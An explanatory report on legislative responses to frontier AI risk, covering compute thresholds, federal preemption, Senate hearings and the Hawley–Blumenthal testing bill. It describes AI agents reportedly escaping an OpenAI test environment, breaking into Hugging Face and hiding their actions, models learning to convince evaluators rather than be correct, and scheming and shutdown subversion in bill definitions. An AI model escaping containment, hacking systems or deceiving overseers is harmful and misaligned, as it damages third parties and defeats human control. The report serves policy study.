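# How legislatures address catastrophic and misalignment risk from advanced AI

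## The risks at issue and what a legislature can do about them

Frontier AI safety legislation is law, enacted or proposed, that aims to stop the most capable AI systems from causing harm on a very large scale. It covers frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. These models write text and computer code and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Legislators began to work seriously on the subject in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on it, and the European Union and South Korea had included rules for the most powerful models in broader AI laws. The US Congress and the UK Parliament had bills before them but had passed no general law of this kind.

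These texts often use the word "catastrophic", and some define it with numbers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that current US state bills set the threshold for deaths at 50 or 100 and for damage at $1 billion. Most of the debate about harm on that scale concerns misalignment, loss of control, and help with chemical or biological weapons.

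### Three dangers

Developers train a model on examples and feedback rather than writing out its behaviour by hand, and they cannot fully predict what it will learn. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals or uses methods that its developers and users did not intend. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that stayed in the same place throughout training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, and nothing in its training had exposed the mistake. Misalignment can also arise when the feedback poorly reflects what people want. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers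 were correct, but no better at finding correct answers.

Missing a coin is harmless, but the same sort of fault in a system with much more ability and access could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Each bill defines the term differently. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They say the system would need the ability to undermine oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity to do so, such as access to cloud computing or permission to run code.

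An incident from the summer of 2026 suggests how loss of control might begin. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of the UK Parliament, describes how AI agents from OpenAI broke out of the company's test environment, got online, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine learning company, and tried to hide what they had done. This was not loss of control in the strict sense, because the agents did not stay beyond OpenAI's reach. But it makes an earlier judgement by Bengio and colleagues less reassuring. Using evidence from before December 2025, they had concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities that loss of control would require, and that models showed the relevant behaviour only in rudimentary forms in laboratory settings.

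A model can help with chemical or biological weapons without any fault, simply by following the instructions of someone who wants to do harm. For example, a would-be attacker with no laboratory training might find a procedure online, try it, fail, and not know why. A model that can diagnose the error removes part of the obstacle. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols.

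It is less clear whether that skill brings a novice much closer to a weapon. Early studies compared people who had an AI model with people who had only the internet, and found small effects or none. A later study found that a model without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help on harmless stand-in tasks. An attacker would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials. Researchers cannot easily settle the question by experiment, because a realistic test might itself break national security law or a weapons treaty. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

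The difference between misuse and misalignment matters for anyone drafting a law because preventing one does not necessarily prevent the other. A filter that refuses dangerous requests does not correct a model that pursues the wrong goal, and a perfectly obedient model would still help a user plan a poisoning.

Legislators also hear about many other harms from AI, including lost jobs, threats to privacy and copyright, and, in an example from Rough's briefing, diagnostic tools that work less well for minority ethnic groups. Fairly modest AI systems can cause these harms, and legislators can often point to constituents who are already affected. These harms compete with catastrophic risk for committee time, and few AI bills become law. According to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, members had introduced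 hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defence legislation.

### How experts disagree

Expert opinion on loss of control varies widely. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find even human extinction plausible. Others think such outcomes implausible, either because AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They disagree mainly about how capable future systems will be, how those systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Testing today's models cannot settle any of these questions.

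The dispute over biological and chemical risk is narrower. Few doubt that models have relevant knowledge, but experts disagree about how much the remaining practical barriers protect the public, and about whether AI mostly helps novices or mostly speeds up skilled people.

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for policymakers the "evidence dilemma". A legislature that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely may still support government action on AI safety. According to a news account posted by Rep. Min's office, Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, told lawmakers at a gathering that "I don't think it's going to kill us", referring to AI, but then urged the federal government to fund AI safety research seriously.

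### What a legislature can do

Much of a legislature's work does not involve passing laws. A committee can hold a hearing, at which invited witnesses submit written testimony, speak briefly and answer questions. It can also demand information from agencies and companies. Congress can commission a study from the Government Accountability Office, its investigative arm, or set up a group of members to write one. A House task force on AI, for example, produced 89 nonbinding recommendations in December 2024.

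A legislature can fund an agency to study or test AI models, and can establish it in statute so that a new administration cannot simply close it. A 2024 Senate bill would have done this for the US AI Safety Institute, but it did not pass. The institute's British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, tests models by agreement with developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that no statute requires companies to cooperate.

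Binding duties on developers vary greatly in how much they require. The lightest is disclosure, which requires a company to publish a plan for managing severe risks or to report accidents. One federal example is the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. According to a summary from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, it would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches or safety incidents to the Commerce Department. A duty of testing requires the developer to look for dangerous abilities, often before release. A duty of audit requires an outsider to check the developer's work. CSIS attributes the reasoning for this to Bengio, who holds that companies should not "grade their own homework". A duty of care is more open-ended. It requires the company to take reasonable precautions,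 and a court decides whether it did, usually after something has gone wrong.

Under a licensing system, a developer may not proceed until an authority agrees. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, recommended a licensing agency to a Senate committee in May 2023. Analysts objected that it could shut out start-ups and open-source developers, to the benefit of firms like OpenAI. Emergency powers leave developers free until a crisis. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu, would require frontier companies to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down a model if catastrophe threatened. The strictest option is a ban, which some bills would apply to superintelligence.

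A legislature can also leave the choice to ministers. The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content. According to Rough, the government had not used the power by October 2026.

CSIS found that the most demanding US state AI bills had so far failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law.

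### How a bill becomes law

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, so a bill's introduction is little evidence that it will pass. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes what normally happens next. The House or Senate refers the bill to a committee. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides which bills get attention, and most get none. A hearing is optional. The most important committee step is the mark-up, a meeting at which members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber.

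Even then, the bill may never reach a vote. In the House, the majority's leaders control the agenda. They can bring up a bill under a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments, and requires a two-thirds majority for passage. Or they can have the Rules Committee write special terms for considering the bill, which then needs only a simple majority.

The Senate gives individual members far more power. It often moves bills forward by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block by objecting. A senator who tells the leadership in advance that they plan to object has placed a "hold" on the bill. Supporters can still proceed without unanimous consent, but they usually need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, and the process takes up days of floor time.

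Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A bill that has not become law when the two-year Congress ends expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next Congress. For every AI bill pending in Congress in December 2026, that deadline was January 2027. State legislatures follow a broadly similar process, with a governor in place of the president.

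Congress has enacted many of its AI provisions in defence and spending bills, partly because those bills have to pass in some form and Senate rules usually allow amendments on unrelated subjects.

A bill can stall at fewer points in the UK, but the government's position is close to decisive. A bill has a formal first reading in the House of Commons, then a debate on its principles, detailed scrutiny in committee, and further debate before a final vote. The House of Lords takes it through similar stages, and the monarch's assent is a formality. The government normally has a majority in the Commons and decides what the House will discuss on most days. A legislator who is not a minister can bring a private member's bill, but the Commons usually sets aside only thirteen Fridays in a session for such bills, and an opponent can often block one by talking until time runs out. The Labour Party promised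 binding rules for developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto and won the election, but according to Rough, it had introduced no such bill as of October 2026.

### Compute thresholds

A law on frontier models has to define which models it covers. Companies and courts can't easily apply a test such as "most capable", so legislators have mostly used the amount of computation that goes into training. A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations (abbreviated as FLOP) above which a legal duty applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as a simple decision rule for matching the burden of regulation to the risk. Compute thresholds are attractive because developers can estimate the amount of computation before training begins, and because models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable.

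President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26 training operations, and most of the US state bills adopted the same figure. The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on models above 10^25, with basic duties from 10^23. In May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26, so the choice between those two thresholds greatly changes how many models are covered. Anthropic's Mythos was not among the three, although its reported ability to find software flaws had led the White House to consider government review of models before release. Epoch AI works from estimates, so the absence may reflect missing data rather than a smaller training run.

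Fixed thresholds for training computation quickly become outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the computation used to train frontier systems doubles roughly every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about twenty months, and a threshold meant for a handful of models comes to cover many that are no longer exceptional.

The more awkward problem is that capable models can fall below the training thresholds. A developer can improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, which adds nothing to the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design might take only 10^24 in another that makes up the difference with more computation during use. Such a model would fall below both the US threshold and the upper European one. None of the regimes the paper compares imposes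 duties based on computation during use. Regulators also rely on the figures companies report and have no independent technical way to check them.

These are good reasons not to rely on computation alone, and some laws also use other criteria. California's law adds a test of the developer's revenue, and the European AI Office can designate a model below the computation threshold as posing systemic risk, the EU's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It is harder to name a replacement for the threshold that would be as easy to apply.

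### Preemption

In the United States, Congress may override state laws on AI. This displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption, and it rests on the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law supreme. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023) distinguishes two forms. Preemption is express when a federal statute explicitly displaces state law, and implied when the statute's structure and purpose show that Congress intended to displace it.

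Implied preemption can arise when federal rules are so pervasive that they leave no room for state ones, as with nuclear safety. It can also arise when state and federal law conflict, either because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals. An earlier edition of the same primer, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), describes a car safety case in which the Supreme Court held that a federal statute displaced state-law claims even though its preemption clause did not cover them. A Congress that wants state AI laws to survive would therefore be safer saying so in the statute.

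Supporters of broad preemption point to the cost of complying with many different rules and to the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents answer that states can try out policies and fill gaps that federal regulators leave. The dispute matters more for frontier AI because Congress has enacted no general safety law for it, so displacing state rules without replacing them would leave developers with no general safety duties under American law.

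The Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in July 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A president generally cannot impose such a moratorium by executive order, according to LawAI, a legal research institute, because an order can direct federal officials but is not a statute. Later proposals in Congress have been narrower. A draft called the Great American AI Act would preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A state's rules on how employers or hospitals use AI would presumably survive, but its frontier safety law might not.

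## Congressional hearings since 2023 and the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) would bar developers from releasing the largest AI models unless they take part in a federal testing programme. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. They had been questioning AI researchers and executives together since May 2023, and much of the bill draws on that testimony. The bill omits the witnesses' boldest recommendation, a licence that the government could refuse.

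### The hearings of 2023

In 2023 Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. On 16 May they heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticizing current AI. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), contains rather little about AI escaping human control. The senators mostly asked about elections, jobs, copyright and whether people could sue AI companies.

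Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman responded by discussing jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" in many ways.

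Altman was more specific when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three reforms. He wanted a new agency that would license any AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, including a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent auditors would check the results. He told another senator that existing models did not need such a scheme, but that future systems would as companies approached AGI. Marcus proposed a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines, and an agency with the power to recall products already in use.

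Montgomery disagreed with both of them. She argued that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Asked whether the country should have an agency for AI, she said "I don't think so", because existing regulators could already act in their own fields. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, saw a difficulty with this approach because a general-purpose model has no single use to regulate; the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud.

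Kennedy was wary of legislating. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might rush to regulate it in a way that damaged it. He also asked them to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone. Marcus was alarmed about unreliable systems, but he thought AGI was not close and suggested it might take 50 years.

Loss of control got much more attention on 25 July, when the subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. In the transcript, which the Senate Judiciary Committee published as *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Russell describes the central problem as how people can keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. His example was social media, where companies trained algorithms to maximise clicks and the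 algorithms learned to do so by manipulating users. With large language models, he said, developers do not even know what the objectives are, because the models learn by imitating people and probably absorb human goals in the process.

Russell asked for a kill switch that would be required to activate if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. This was hypothetical in 2023, but the Hugging Face break-in of 2026 would have met his condition. He also wanted the government to force systems off the market if they broke certain rules. A company would have a strong reason to find out how its own systems worked if it had to either prove that a fault would never recur or go out of business.

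Bengio told the senators that AI might reach human-level intelligence within a few years or decades, and that five years would not be enough time to prepare. He recommended licences, independent audits and limits on systems with unacceptable risks. His rough guess was that the right regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of 100. Since some people would ignore any rule, he also wanted secure laboratories, run by several allied countries, to work on defences against rogue AI.

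Amodei devoted most of his opening statement to biological weapons, but his main proposal applied to every severe risk. New and more powerful models would have to pass a battery of safety tests before release, some run by outsiders and by national security experts in government. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to test models well. Developers often discovered what a model would do only by releasing it widely, and that release created the danger. If regulators could not measure the risk, he said, their approval would be a "rubber stamp". He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests, as long as it happened fast.

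Blumenthal said he had concluded that the country needed a regulatory body that would also fund research on systems that might resist being switched off. Hawley, by contrast, said the "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI. He questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic and raised the low pay of Kenyan workers who had screened disturbing material for ChatGPT. His worry about corporate power probably explains why S. 2938, a bill largely about dangerous AI systems, also mentions labour markets and economic competition.

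### A licence on paper

Within weeks, the senators turned the testimony into a framework for a US AI law, which they announced on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the framework's five goals: a licensing system under an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harm, national security and international competition, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children.

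According to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023), the framework would have required companies to get a licence for "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and for models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The first category resembles Altman's idea of licensing by capability, and the second resembles IBM's idea of regulating by use. *Oversight of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, adds that the oversight body could have audited applicants and that individuals could have sued companies for harm. The framework would also have made clear that Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, did not protect AI companies.

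Blumenthal hoped to have detailed legislation ready by the end of 2023. The framework did not become law, and it left open the hard question of which models to regulate. Courts cannot easily apply "sophisticated" as a test, and citing GPT-4 as an example would have tied the law to a model that newer ones soon overtook. When the senators introduced a testing bill two years later, they used a numerical threshold instead.

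### A different mood in 2025

By then the politics had changed. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put innovation and removing barriers ahead of safety rules. The industry's position had shifted too. In 2023 Altman had more or less asked for a requirement that companies get government approval before releasing models, but in May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that such a requirement would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

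Yet some members were discussing AGI more directly than the Judiciary subcommittee had in its first hearing. In June 2025 the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why the United States must lead in AI, with Jack Clark of Anthropic among the witnesses. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to contend with. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, said he was working on a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values. Members of Congress often cite competition with China as a reason not to regulate, but members also used this hearing on that competition to raise the risks of AGI.

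### What the testing bill requires

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. It covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Secretary may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it. This protects developers from an agency expanding its own authority, but it also makes the threshold, which will soon be outdated, very hard to update. The bill has no second test, such as revenue or demonstrated ability, to cover dangerous models trained with less computation.

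The duties fall on anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered system for commercial use. If a company published the weights of a covered model, a small firm that substantially modified it for sale would therefore owe the same duties as the company that built it.

A developer must participate in the Energy Department's testing programme and give the department whatever it requests and needs for the work. That may include the system's code, its training data and its weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy of the model. A developer that does not comply may not deploy the system. The fine for breaking these rules is at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

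The Energy Department, which oversees the national nuclear weapons laboratories and has long done classified work, would have 90 days to set up the programme. Its staff would test how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". They would attack the models as skilled criminals might, arrange independent assessments where feasible, and give each developer a formal report. They would also recommend ways to contain dangerous systems.

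Part of the programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems might escape human control or threaten humanity's existence. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The bill would require officials to present nationalization to Congress as one option, but it would not let the government take over a company.

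Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight. If the department took the full 90 days allowed to set up the testing programme, nine months would remain for testing. In the plan, the Secretary would recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements based on the test results, propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and say whether the country needed a new agency. The Secretary would update the plan every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

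So the licence proposed in 2023 survives only as something the department might recommend later. S. 2938 would require models to be tested, but not to pass the tests, as Amodei had asked. It sets no pass mark and does not give the department the power to block a model because of its results. A developer could take part, hand over its weights, receive an alarming report and release the model anyway. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* therefore overstates the bill when it describes it as prohibiting deployment until a model meets safety criteria.

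There is a reasonable case for testing models first and setting standards later. Amodei had also said that the science of testing was in its infancy. A legal pass mark based on poor tests might give false comfort or keep harmless models off the market. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress empirical data for later rules. But if testing revealed a serious danger in the first year, the government would have to persuade the company to hold the model back, rely on some other law, or wait for Congress to act again.

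### Testing the definitions

The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is very broad. An AI system meets it by doing any one of the following:

- behaving contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviating from rules that its designers or operators have set;
- altering its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
- operating beyond the scope that people intended;
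- pursuing goals different from the intended ones;
- subverting mechanisms for oversight or shutdown;
- otherwise behaving unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity.

A chatbot that writes 260 words when a user asks for a 200-word summary has behaved contrary to its instructions, which on a literal reading is enough to meet the bill's definition. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for something much more serious. The bill lists the items in its definition as alternatives, and only the last one mentions harm, though a lawyer might argue that the word "otherwise" in that item implies that all the earlier ones concern harm to humanity too.

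The Energy Department would use the definition to decide what to look for, and nobody would be fined because a model met it. The danger is that the department's statistics would be useless. Practically every model sometimes ignores an instruction, so the measured likelihood of an adverse incident would be close to certainty for all of them. Competent officials would presumably separate trivial faults from attempts to disable a monitor, but the bill does not require them to. The definition would do more harm if a later law used it in a reporting duty or licence condition, since a company might then have to report thousands of ordinary mistakes.

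The bill separately defines "scheming behavior" as behaviour by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators, including by hiding its abilities and objectives. This definition is narrower and closer to what researchers worry about, but it leaves testers to decide whether a false statement is deception or a mistake. The list of adverse incidents also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". It is hard to see how a laboratory could test one model for that before anyone had used it.

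The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that can work autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, match or exceed people in most cognitive tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. Despite the name, a system doesn't have to exceed human ability, so the definition includes much of what others call AGI.

The bill's definition of "deploy," by contrast, is too narrow. It covers selling, releasing or otherwise providing access to a system outside the developer's custody, but not using it inside the company. A developer could therefore set thousands of copies to work on its own research without breaching the ban on deployment. The ban also would not have applied to a model still in OpenAI's test environment, where the Hugging Face incident began.

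The duty to provide information might apply more broadly than the ban. It covers every covered developer, and the bill defines developers to include someone "taking steps to initiate a training run". The Energy Department could argue that this lets it request information early. A company could reply that a covered system is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so no system is covered until its training passes that threshold. Either way, the department would have to know what to ask about, and the bill does not require developers to report when they start a training run or begin using a model internally.

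The bill also has clear gaps. Developers must participate from the day it becomes law, but the programme might not exist for another 90 days, and the bill does not specify whether they could release models in the meantime. It sets no deadline for the department to finish a test, provides no money for the programme, and includes no specific rules for protecting the model weights that the department collects. A government store of the most advanced models' weights would be an obvious target for spies. A committee could fix these gaps at mark-up without changing the bill's design.

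### Support and objections

The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a response to concerns other than loss of control. According to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, their memo mentioned loss of control and weaponisation, but Hawley's statement was about national security, civil liberties and labour protections, and Blumenthal's was about infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. This emphasis may have helped the bill politically, because a senator who thinks loss of control far-fetched could still want to know how AI will affect jobs.

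Outside groups took the larger danger more seriously. Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* that if companies were right that AI could surpass human intelligence, Congress needed to get serious about oversight. His argument assumes only that legislators should plan for the chance that the companies are right.

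The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to everyone, has made the most detailed case for the bill. Its *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises the disclosure rule because it would show the government what companies had built, the 360-day plan because it would force Congress to return to the subject, and the precedent of imposing even small burdens on AI development. MIRI criticises the bill for requiring no disclosure before training or internal use, since a superintelligent system could be dangerous before its developer released it. This criticism seems right, and the gap is the bill's most serious weakness as a response to loss of control. MIRI also objects that the permanent plan need not address superintelligence developed abroad.

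The main opposition has been to federal AI regulation in general. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The innovation argument has less force against S. 2938 than against a licensing system, because a developer that cooperates may release what it likes. It still has some force, because companies would have to trust the government with their most valuable secrets, and the fine is severe enough that few would risk disputing whether a request was reasonable. IBM's 2023 objection also applies, since the bill selects models by the computation used to train them, regardless of how people use them.

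### The push for a vote

The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee rather than Judiciary, where the sponsors had held their hearings. Almost a year later, they were still asking for a vote. In September 2026, soon after several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about existential risk, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to the congressional leadership. According to Solender, they wrote that rogue agents' attacks on public websites and systems had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November elections.

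Hawley held his own hearing on 30 September, in a Homeland Security subcommittee he chaired, titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Homeland Security Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). While witnesses in 2023 had warned about what AI systems might do, witnesses at this hearing explained the Hugging Face break-in (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

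The witnesses included researchers from METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo recommended compulsory evaluations during development and internal use, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Such a requirement would fill the largest gap in S. 2938. He also wanted developers to preserve their agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works, so that people could see what an agent did and why.

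Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thought existing law could already address much of the harm from AI agents. People harmed by an agent might sue under state law, and the Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair or deceptive practices. Criminal law was less promising, because hacking offences may require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote with humans in mind. Ohm urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, so they would pay for damage even if they had not been careless.

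Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues were more worried about China. Rick Scott of Florida said the country had to stay competitive in AI, and Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged the fears but did not want to fall behind. Ashley Moody of Florida was more open to new rules and asked about incident reporting. The Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards. A day after AI executives signed new voluntary commitments at the White House, Andy Kim of New Jersey said there was a growing understanding that such commitments would not be enough.

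Blumenthal used the hearing to urge support for S. 2938. Hawley, though still its lead sponsor, spent more of his time on liability. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable, in both civil and criminal law, for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Testing under S. 2938 might find a dangerous tendency before it harmed anyone. Liability would apply after the harm, but the prospect of it gives a company a reason to be careful while leaving it to choose its own precautions. Liability does little, however, against a disaster so large that no company could pay for it.

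Wider Senate talks on AI safety had also stalled by the end of September, and S. 2938 had not become law by early December. Like every other pending bill, it will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

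## AI and chemical and biological weapons in Congress

Members of Congress from both parties have found it easier to agree about AI-assisted weapons than about AI escaping human control. Terrorists and hostile states are familiar dangers, and worrying about them does not require a view on superintelligence. So far the agreement has led only to modest measures. In July 2026 the House passed a bill to support research on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which an attacker might use to make a dangerous pathogen. Congress has not passed the stronger bills, which would require such screening or have the government review AI models for weapons risks before release.

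### Amodei's warning

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, submitted to the Senate in July 2023, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI by how soon he expected them. He considered privacy, bias and misinformation to be problems already. He expected large-scale misuse of science, above all biology, in two or three years, and loss of control later. He asked the senators to concentrate on the misuse of science. He wrote that the long-term risks might well be real, but that their "abstract and distant nature" made them hard to approach as policy, and that dealing with nearer dangers would be good practice for handling them.

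Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI models could supply the specialised knowledge needed for some steps in misusing biology. Amodei reported that the models of the time could fill in some of the harder steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years if progress continued and developers added no safeguards. Reuters reported the reaction under the headline *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

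The senators could do little to check the claim. Amodei outlined the findings without figures and offered the details in private briefings. His forecast was an extrapolation, and he did not describe any comparison between novices with and without a model, which would help show how much difference the model made.

The three years ended in July 2026, and the evidence since Amodei's testimony is mixed. OpenAI's o3 model did well at troubleshooting virology protocols, which suggests that he was right about models' knowledge, but studies disagree about how much models help novices.

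The usual reply to warnings like Amodei's is that the main barrier is laboratory skill, not knowledge. A novice with correct instructions can still fail in the laboratory, and the o3 result measured only answers to questions. This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot can make a complete beginner a serious threat, but it is less reassuring about people who have some training and lack only specialised advice. The barrier may also get lower. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, point to the rise of automated laboratories and AI agents, which could take over some of the work that now requires manual skill.

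Amodei mainly recommended compulsory testing, but he also wanted tighter control of advanced chips and strict security for stored models. He wrote that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He also conceded that rules binding only responsible developers are limited, because bad actors could build their own AI, steal a model, or adapt an open-source model if a powerful enough one became available.

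### A review office for frontier models

Nine months later, Senators Mitt Romney (Republican, Utah), Jerry Moran (Republican, Kansas), Jack Reed (Democrat, Rhode Island) and Angus King (independent, Maine) proposed a framework that took up the weapons part of this agenda. The Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* calls it the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with the extreme risks of advanced AI, by which the senators meant biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. It would have applied only to the largest and most advanced models. AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, dates it to 16 April 2024 and notes that it suggested several possible oversight bodies without choosing one.

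In December the group, now with Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, turned the framework into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Hassan's office. The new office would write a "take-home test" for developers to check their own models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks before deployment. It would then have 90 days to review a model's safeguards, with a presumption in favour of approval. The sponsors compared this to CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investments for threats to national security.

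The bill also included much of what Amodei had asked for on security. It would require developers to protect their models from theft, owners of the most advanced data centres to report the centres' locations, and cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers.

The Romney bill was in one respect stronger than the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, S. 2938, which sets no standard that a model must pass. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) summarises the Romney bill as prohibiting the deployment of risky models. Two Republicans were thus willing to sponsor something close to a licence, provided that it covered only weapons and cyberattacks and that approval was the normal result. The bill did not cover loss of control, and the senators' description of the danger had also narrowed. In April, Romney had spoken of enormous risks "to national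 security and our humanity at large". In December, after Donald Trump had won the presidential election, Romney repeated the sentence but left out "and our humanity at large".

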